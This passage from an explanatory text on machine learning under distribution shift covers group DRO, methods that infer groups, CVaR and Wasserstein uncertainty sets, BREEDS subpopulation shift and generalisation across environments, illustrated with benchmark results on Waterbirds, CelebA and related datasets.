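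The algorithm needs a group label for every training example. The trained model does not take the group as an input, so users do not need to know a new example's group.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test the method. The shift is synthetic, because they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

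The second image dataset, CelebA, consists of unmodified photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the misleading attribute because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

The researchers first trained large networks in the usual way, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The other two rows of the table use regularisation, which is any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One row uses a much stronger penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other uses early stopping, in this case after a single pass through the data. All figures are worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

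| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy was between 91.8% and 97.4% in all twelve cases, so it gave almost no sign of these differences.

Group DRO made no difference on CelebA under the usual settings because a network that gets every training example right has almost no loss in any group. The average and worst-group objectives are then both close to their minimum, and neither gives the network a reason to change. The failures appear only on new pictures, since a network can memorise a small group without learning anything that carries over. Strong regularisation rules out a perfect fit, so the network has to give up accuracy somewhere. With the strong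 penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group's *training* examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. (The gain on Waterbirds under the usual settings doesn't quite fit this account, as both networks were right on every training picture.)

A model can still generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

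A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. ERM scored 63.7% and 47.8%, so most of group DRO's improvement on these datasets came from giving small groups more weight. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

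### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee assumes that the developer has chosen the right groups, though an approximate choice can be good enough. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four unrelated attributes, which gave the method 64 groups to protect. Its accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, but a developer who does not suspect that gender matters has no particular reason to record who wears lipstick.

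The groups also need accurate labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods, including group DRO, using either true group labels or labels from an automated tool. Scores were generally lower with the automated labels, which contained mistakes. Some results also fluctuated because the validation data, the held-out examples used to choose a model's settings, had only two examples from each minority group. With only two pictures from an unusual group in the cow and camel example, A would score at least as well as B 54% of the time, even though A's true accuracy on that group is 20 points lower.

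If a group has no training examples, group DRO cannot compute that group's loss. Other methods can still run, but they tend to do much worse. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with no unusual pairings in the training data. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% on the ordinary version to 46.4% on this one. Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model, fell from 79.1% to 61.5%.

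Finally, the guarantee assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. If cows on sand in a new place are mostly photographed at dusk, A's accuracy on them might be 40% instead of the guaranteed 60%. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) estimate the relationship between inputs and labels separately for several sources or random subsamples, and let the test relationship be a mixture of these estimates. They also let the inputs move a short distance from a set of unlabelled test inputs. This covers more shifts than group DRO, but the developer needs unlabelled data from the test distribution and has to choose how far both the mixture and the inputs may move.

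### Finding groups without labelling every example

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, so many methods try to infer the groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with extra copies of those examples. The idea is that a briefly trained model mostly learns the easy association, such as water with waterbirds, and so makes its mistakes on the unusual pairings.

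On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of its mistakes, against 1.2% of the training data. The published figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on their usual background, water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the data. Removing these from the set of mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

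Just Train Twice still needed group labels to choose settings, such as how long to train the first model. If that model trains for too long, it may fit all the training data and leave no misclassified examples to duplicate. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy did better, at 72.6% and 47.2%.

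A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice did equally well on Waterbirds with 119 validation pictures. But the Waterbirds validation set is artificially balanced so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. These 119 pictures would therefore include about 13 waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample of 119 training pictures would include one or two. Sagawa and colleagues caution that choosing settings would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what a developer would normally have.

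Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that anyone with group-labelled validation data should also train on it. They first train a network in the usual way on all the training data. They then discard its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction, and fit a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This second step takes very little computation because it changes only the weights on existing features.

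Retraining the last layer works because networks often learn the useful features even when they rely on misleading ones. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network that had seen no unusual pairings of bird and background in training improved even more, from 38.4% to 94%. However, the last layer can only use the features that earlier layers pass on. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes in those earlier layers, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024).

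Some methods don't use group labels even to choose settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with the methods above, taking most of the figures for existing methods from earlier papers. GEORGE groups examples whose learned features are similar. ExMap groups examples by which parts of the image influenced the prediction. The paper's own method, a neural classification tree, repeatedly separates examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. It uses the settings that give the highest validation accuracy on the worst of its inferred groups.

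| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 96.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Neural classification tree | None | 88.0% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
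| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

On these two datasets, the best methods without group labels match or nearly match group DRO, but they depend on the unusual groups being hard to learn. Garg and colleagues calculate that if 5% of examples are unusual pairings, and a first model follows the misleading attribute 98% of the time, about 72% of its mistakes will be unusual pairings. If the unusual examples are easy to learn, they can no longer be identified from the model's mistakes. On a digit dataset where one group was simply rare, the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below ERM's 93.9%.

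Waterbirds and CelebA are still standard tests, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses both. Published comparisons often rely on group labels more than the methods' descriptions suggest. For instance, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, including models from methods designed to work without group labels. Even if a method needs no group labels, a developer without them cannot measure worst-group accuracy to check whether it worked.

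### Spurious features that nobody listed

A developer can't solve the problem by recording every attribute that might mislead a model. Two labels and 20 yes-or-no attributes produce about 2.1 million groups, roughly 13 times the number of training pictures in CelebA, so most groups would be empty.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious features by starting from a model's mistakes instead of a predefined list. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models learn from very large collections of data and have no single task whose groups one could define in advance. GPT-4o, one of these models, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. The researchers had it propose misleading features that might explain its mistakes, and human reviewers accepted 194 cases. In one type of mistake, the model answers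 that the weather is rainy because somebody is holding an umbrella, even though the image shows the sun shining.

To test each explanation, they generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, without changing the correct answer. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The 124 remaining cases form the SpuriVerse benchmark. Few of their features would have appeared on a list of attributes such as background and gender.

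The researchers then tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best was right on 37.9% of the 124 original questions, less than the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to the researchers selecting questions that GPT-4o had previously got wrong. That is why GPT-4o scored only 15.3%, and similar models probably make many of the same mistakes. On the generated images, which are a somewhat fairer test, the best score was 51.5%, from a model that scored 82.0% on the random questions. Neither test measures how often spurious features cause mistakes in ordinary use.

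Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some spurious features, and its accuracy on questions involving different spurious features rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on the random questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. When they added ordinary questions to the training data, accuracy was 64.8% on the spurious-feature questions and 74.5% on the random ones.

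The researchers suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features and attending to the whole scene. It may also have learned a cruder habit of avoiding whichever answer looks most obvious. A model could improve that way because a prominent feature points to a wrong answer in every fine-tuning example. The habit would also explain the loss on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Whether the fine-tuned model is better on average depends on how often its users ask each kind of question. With the figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuning on the generated images alone improves average performance only if more than about a quarter of the questions resemble those in SpuriVerse.

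## Unknown subpopulations and sets of nearby distributions

A developer who cannot list the groups can ask for good performance on every part of the population above a certain size. Alternatively, the developer can choose a measure of distance between distributions and ask for good performance on every distribution within a certain distance of P. Both approaches replace the list of groups with a number that the developer has to choose, either the minimum size or the maximum distance.

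### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

Fix a fraction α, such as 0.1. A distribution Q describes a subpopulation holding at least α of the data if P is a mixture of Q and some other distribution Q′:

$$P = \beta Q + (1-\beta)Q', \qquad \beta \ge \alpha.$$

The uncertainty set contains every such Q, whether it describes cows on sand, pictures taken at dusk or a collection with nothing obvious in common. Since βQ is only part of P, no example can be more than 1/α times as probable under Q as under P. Conversely, any Q within this limit belongs to the set, because subtracting αQ from P never leaves a negative probability.

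Finding the worst Q therefore means choosing a weight between 0 and 1/α for each example, with the weights averaging 1. The weighted loss is highest when the fraction α of examples with the highest losses get the maximum weight and the rest get 0. The worst risk is then the average loss over that fraction. This is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) over examples, whereas Robey and colleagues applied CVaR to perturbations.

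Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it in a form that suits training:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best η is a cut-off between the worst fraction α of examples and the rest. Suppose ten examples have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and α is 0.2. The worst two losses average 4, and with η = 3 the formula gives 3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4. A training algorithm can adjust η together with the model's parameters, and only examples with losses above η affect the parameters.

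Duchi and Namkoong show with a simple estimation problem that CVaR can protect a group that nobody has labelled. Suppose 90% of the data are scattered around 0 and 10% around 10, with the same spread, and the model must summarise them with one number, using squared error as the loss. ERM gives 1, close to the large group. As α approaches zero, the CVaR solution approaches 5, the number a developer who knew the groups would choose to minimise the higher of the two group risks.

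CVaR belongs to a larger family of uncertainty sets. Let w be the ratio of an example's probability under Q to its probability under P, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0 (here f is not the model). The f-divergence between the two distributions is

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w)\big],$$

and an f-divergence ball contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. The choice f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives a version of the χ² divergence. CVaR is the limiting case in which f is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it. The other choices penalise large weights gradually. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst risk over any of these balls is the highest value of a mixture of CVaRs with different α, but that it is hard to say which subpopulation sizes a given radius protects.

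### Under 0-1 loss, the lowest average error wins

In the cow and camel example, a tenth of the training pictures show unusual pairings, so α = 0.1 looks like the natural choice for protecting them. The table shows where each classifier's mistakes fall, as a share of all pictures.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on usual pairings | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Mistakes on unusual pairings | 4.0% | 2.0% |
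| All mistakes | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Error rate in the worst tenth | 58% | 92% |
| Error rate on unusual pairings | 40% | 20% |

The worst tenth of the pictures contains all of a classifier's mistakes, and the rest are pictures it gets right. A misclassifies 5.8% of all pictures and B misclassifies 9.2%, so their error rates on their worst tenths are 58% and 92%. A is therefore better by CVaR, whereas B is better by worst-group accuracy. B's worst tenth consists mostly of cows on grass and camels on sand that B happens to misclassify. This subpopulation has the required size, but no real place is likely to have those pictures without the cows on grass that B classifies correctly.

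Another value of α would not help. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove that under 0-1 loss

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(f) = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\text{error rate of } f}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest CVaR for every α. If α is below 5.8%, both classifiers score 100% and CVaR cannot distinguish them. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that for other non-negative losses, CVaR is also the mean loss divided by α whenever at most a fraction α of the losses are above zero.

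Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved the corresponding result for f-divergence balls. With 0-1 loss, the classifier with the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk, as long as that worst-case risk is below 1. The loss on each example depends only on whether the classifier is wrong, and the adversary, who picks the worst Q, can reweight each example separately. The adversary therefore does the most damage by giving every mistake the same high weight and every correct answer the same low weight, so the worst-case risk depends only on the ordinary error rate. For the χ² ball of radius 1, for example, an error rate of p becomes p + √(p(1 − p)), capped at 1, which is 29% for A and 38% for B.

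Developers train on continuous losses, so this theorem alone does not rule out a benefit from DRO training. Hu and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that benefit. If the model is flexible enough to represent any classifier and P is known exactly, DRO with the usual training losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. With limited data and two labels, any model that DRO training can converge to is also one that ERM can converge to with a steeper loss, which penalises large losses more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. In regression, where the training loss is often also the loss that matters in use, DRO can give protection, as it does in Duchi and Namkoong's estimation problem.

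### Restricting what the adversary may reweight

Hu and colleagues address this by reintroducing groups. The user sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary may change only the groups' shares, within an f-divergence ball, whereas group DRO puts no limit on the shares. The adversary can no longer pick out individual mistakes, so the theorem does not apply.

They compared ERM, DRO without groups and DRO with groups on eight datasets, using linear models. The groups were the labels in some tests and subcategories of the labels in others, giving twelve comparisons in total. DRO without groups had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve. By the theorem, it therefore did no better than ERM even on its own worst-case criterion when the loss was whether each prediction was wrong. When the worst case covered only changes in group shares, DRO with groups had a lower worst-case error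 than ERM in eleven of the twelve. On a letter-recognition dataset with groups based on the labels, it reduced this worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, while average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) restricts the adversary without a list of groups, by protecting only subpopulations defined by the inputs alone. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. Under ordinary CVaR, the worst tenth for an otherwise perfect classifier is exactly the mislabelled examples, and training to fit them would be pointless. An adversary that sees only the inputs cannot single them out. The restriction makes no difference for cows and camels, because each picture determines its label, so the adversary can isolate the classifier's mistakes by choosing pictures.

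Zhai and colleagues keep the original criterion but use a randomized classifier. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every example. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, its average accuracy is still 90%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 100% for a single model to 20%. The method spreads the risk of a mistake over more examples without lowering the average error. This helps someone who would otherwise always get the wrong answer, but it might be hard to explain to a patient that their diagnosis depended on a random draw.

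### Letting the examples move

A distribution in an f-divergence ball cannot give positive probability to an input that has probability zero under P, because the ratio w would be infinite. In practice the restriction is tighter, since training replaces P with the collected examples and the adversary can only reweight those. For example, if no training picture shows a cow on a beach, the adversary cannot add one, whatever the values of f and ρ.

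Wasserstein balls remove this restriction by measuring how far examples have to move. Choose a cost c(z, z′) for changing an example z into z′, such as the distance between two pictures. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other,

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big],$$

where M ranges over all ways of pairing examples from P with examples from Q. The uncertainty set contains every Q within a distance ρ of P. If changing a label has infinite cost, only the inputs can move.

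Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a duality result that turns this search over distributions into a search around each example:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} R_Q(f) = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(f;z') - \gamma\,c(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The inner expression is an adversarial attack with a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost. The attack can move an example any distance, but it stops when moving further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. Ordinary adversarial training instead gives each example its own fixed limit, whereas here the whole distribution shares one budget for the average distance moved. Suppose a classifier gets every example right, with a tenth of the examples lying 0.05 from the decision boundary and the rest lying 1 away.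 A limit of 0.01 on each example causes no mistakes. With a shared budget of 0.01, moving the nearby tenth across the boundary uses 0.005, and the remaining 0.005 is enough to move another 0.5% of the examples across, so the worst-case error is 10.5%.

Solving this problem exactly for a neural network is usually impractical, so Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ instead of the radius ρ. If the loss is smooth in the inputs and γ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak that simple gradient steps can find. Training takes five to ten times as long as ERM and gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A large penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the guarantees cover only small to moderate movement.

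Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls suit different shifts. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, where one pixel changes colour in every picture, the Kullback-Leibler and χ² divergences are infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is small. When the share of unusual pairings rises from 0.1 to 0.5, no picture's weight exceeds 5, so both divergences are finite. But turning cows on grass into cows on sand changes most of the background, so the Wasserstein distance is large if the cost compares pixels. A Wasserstein ball large enough to include that change may also allow pictures in which the cow has turned into a camel but the label is still "cow".

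*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set that combines small movements with large ones. Every example may move a distance of up to ε, and then a share s of the probability may move anywhere. If s is zero, only the small movements remain, and the worst error under 0-1 loss is the adversarial error. If ε is zero, the set is a ball in total variation distance. If both are above zero, the worst error is s plus the adversarial error at distance ε, up to 100%, provided the classifier is wrong on at least one possible input. The share s therefore adds the same amount to every classifier's error and cannot change which one ranks higher, much as in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

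The set is more useful for conformal prediction, the task Aolaritei and colleagues have in mind, in which a model gives a list of possible labels that should include the right one with a stated probability. The method scores how poorly each label fits an input and keeps every label whose score is below a threshold chosen using held-out data. To guarantee 90% coverage when 5% of cases may change arbitrarily, the threshold must cover 95% of the held-out scores and then be raised to allow for how much the small movements can increase a score. The higher threshold makes the list of possible labels longer.

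### Choosing the radius

All these sets need a size. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that if the set leaves out the true test distribution, the worst-case risk is no longer an upper bound on the true risk, and that if the set is very large, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

Cows and camels show what a choice of radius amounts to. With Hu and colleagues' grouped version of the χ² ball, and a radius that is not too large, the worst-case risk is

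$$R_P(f) + \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma(f),$$

where σ(f) is the standard deviation of the risk across groups, weighted by the groups' shares. This gives 5.8 + 11.4√ρ percent for A and 9.2 + 3.6√ρ percent for B, so B is better once ρ exceeds about 0.19. At that radius, the adversary can raise the share of unusual pairings to exactly 0.1 + 0.3√ρ, or about 0.23, which is where the two accuracy lines crossed in the original example. Choosing ρ is therefore the same decision as choosing the highest plausible m, but in units that are harder to compare with anything a developer knows about the world.

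Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of f and ρ an open question and offer two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by the value to be predicted, divide them into five equal groups and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group in held-out data. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. In their simulations, both gave good results on the worst subpopulation with a moderate loss on average. However, both require somebody to choose groups in order to set the radius, and the method was meant to avoid that choice.

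A more cautious set also requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that when f grows like $w^k$ for large weights, the excess worst-case risk shrinks with the sample size n at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ for k of 2 or more. For k = 1.5, which allows larger weights, the rate is only about $n^{-1/3}$. Halving the excess takes four times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case. In practice the radius may matter less than the type of model, as Liu and colleagues found with tabular data.

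### Subpopulations missing from the training data

Benchmark designers also use the term "subpopulation shift" when the test subpopulations are entirely absent from the training data, as in *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020). CVaR does not cover this case. For example, a model might learn the label "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, and then have to recognise a papillon as a dog.

The BREEDS tasks reuse ImageNet's photographs and labels. Santurkar and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes into superclasses, which the model has to predict, and randomly split the original classes within each superclass between training and test. They started from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but rearranged it by hand because it often groups things that look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". Since all the photographs come from one dataset, differences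 in how people collected them should have little effect.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training. For the last column, the researchers retrained the final layer on labelled pictures of the new subclasses.

| Task | Subclasses per superclass | Familiar subclasses | New subclasses | New subclasses, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
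| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

People handled new subclasses much better. Crowd workers saw pictures from two unnamed superclasses, then sorted new pictures into one or the other. Their accuracy fell only slightly on new subclasses, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than the workers on familiar subclasses but less accurate on new ones. Training methods designed for synthetic perturbations barely helped. Adversarial training and randomly erasing parts of the picture raised the share of accuracy that carried over to new subclasses by a few percentage points at most. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports more progress with generative classifiers, which model what pictures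 of each class look like. On Living-17 and especially Entity-30, they were more accurate on new subclasses than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

Neither kind of ball describes this shift well. Papillons have probability zero under P, so no reweighting produces them, and a photograph of a Pekinese is far from one of a papillon in pixel distance. A guarantee would need an assumption about how new subclasses relate to familiar ones. BREEDS supplies one by splitting subclasses at random, which makes the two sets comparable on average. When Santurkar and colleagues instead chose test subclasses that were only distantly related to the training ones, accuracy on them fell considerably further, while accuracy on familiar subclasses stayed about the same. The new breeds or products that a deployed model is used on are not chosen by a random split, so the size of the drop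 in BREEDS is partly a result of its design.

A model may also be overconfident on new subclasses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) compared accuracy with confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen label. For a ResNet-50 on Living-17, accuracy fell from 89.2% on familiar subclasses to 56.8% on new ones, but average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. The researchers then corrupted pictures of familiar subclasses, with blur or noise for example, until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subclasses. Across four datasets, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 points on new subclasses. These networks were trained only on each task's own pictures, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

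Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, compared with 29 to 40 on the other datasets. The task was to name an organism's order, and the test species were absent from the training data. Each order had about 137 training species on average, while each superclass in Living-17 had two training subclasses. This suggests that a new subclass reduces accuracy less when the training data cover many related ones, although the datasets differ in other ways.

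### Changed proportions and new subclasses need different methods

"Subpopulation shift" can mean that the proportions of subpopulations change or that new subpopulations appear, and the same class hierarchy can produce either kind of shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses the BREEDS hierarchy to divide ImageNet into domains and then varies their proportions. When only the proportions change, the training data contain examples of every subpopulation in the test data, and the main assumption is that each subpopulation has the same distribution in both. Reweighting the training data cannot supply examples of new subpopulations, so the model has to have learned features that the new subclasses share with the old ones.

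In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separate these cases in a taxonomy of four types. They treat an input as a combination of core features, which determine the label, and attributes such as the background. The last column applies their types to cows and camels.

| Type | Problem in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute mostly accompanies one label | Most cows stand on grass |
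| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare | Few pictures of either animal at night |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | Few camels |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes never occur | No pictures in snow |

The researchers tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. No method in the main comparison had access to attribute labels for training or choosing settings. Methods that need groups, such as group DRO, treated each class as a group instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four methods. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays.

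| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Living-17 | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

CVaR training, the only one of these methods designed to protect every large subpopulation, has the lowest average. Most of its deficit comes from two text datasets, MultiNLI and a set of clinical notes. Without them, its average would be slightly higher than ERM's, at 58.0% compared with 57.2%. It also beats ERM on Waterbirds and CheXpert, so it can help despite the theorem about 0-1 loss, but not reliably. Even a crude choice of groups, one per label, gave a larger and more consistent gain.

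The gains were almost entirely on spurious correlations and class imbalance. Yang and colleagues found little improvement over ERM on attribute imbalance, and concluded that the field had made no progress on attribute generalisation. Rebalancing the data did not help with missing attributes, whether they rebalanced while training the whole network or only its last layer.

They found a partial solution to choosing settings without group labels. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst *label* was highest gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when they chose the stopping point by overall accuracy. The gap was larger on CelebA, at 5.0 points. This rule needs no knowledge of attributes, but it works only to the extent that accuracy on the vulnerable subpopulation affects accuracy on some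 label. In the cow and camel example, it would choose A, as grouping by animal alone did.

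## A probability distribution over environments

An uncertainty set specifies which test distributions may occur, and a distribution over environments, Π, also specifies how often each one occurs. If hospitals are random draws from Π, data from several of them provide evidence about hospitals in general, much as data from several patients provide evidence about their hospital.

### Training and test environments come from the same source

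Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) formalized this idea in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. In their application, a laboratory instrument measures several properties of each cell in a patient's blood, and a pathologist marks the cells of one type by hand. Each patient is an environment, because the distribution of cells differs from person to person. The task is to label a new patient's cells automatically, using labelled cells from earlier patients.

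The training environments e₁, …, e_N are independent draws from Π, and so is the environment where the model is later used. Each training environment supplies n labelled examples. The aim is a low average risk over Π, which the developer estimates by averaging over the training environments:

$$\hat R_\Pi(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R_{e_i}(f).$$

Environments may differ in their inputs, in the relationship between inputs and labels, or in both. The strong assumption is that the new environment comes from the same source as the old ones.

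In this method, the classifier also receives the new patient's unlabelled cells, so it can adapt to them. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a classifier can reach the lowest possible risk in almost every environment if the distribution of inputs determines the relationship between inputs and labels. If it doesn't, the lowest average risk the classifier can reach is generally higher than the average risk achievable with a separate classifier for each environment. The second case applies to the background-only version of the cow and camel data, because unlabelled backgrounds contain no information about m, the share of unusual pairings.

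The first experiment used blood samples from 35 people, 10 for training and 25 for testing. The adaptive classifier mislabelled 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on all the cells pooled.

### The sample size that matters is the number of environments

The 2011 paper bounds the gap between the estimated and true average risk for all the models in a class at once. In the simplest case, and leaving out constants, the bound is

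$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Measuring more cells per patient shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of patients.

Suppose the developer knows a single fixed model's exact error rate in each of N environments. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with environments in place of examples. With 95% confidence, the model's average error rate over the N environments is within 61 percentage points of its average over Π for N = 5, within 43 points for N = 10 and within 14 points for N = 100. The developer would need 10,000 environments to get within 1.4 points, the same margin that 10,000 examples gave in the ordinary case.

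These margins allow for error rates anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the real uncertainty is smaller when environments are alike. Suppose m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.3. The error rates of classifiers A and B are (2 + 38m)% and (8 + 12m)%, so their averages over Π are 7.7% and 9.8%. Data from three randomly chosen places would rank the two correctly about 94% of the time. But a developer with data from three places would not know that m never exceeds 0.3.

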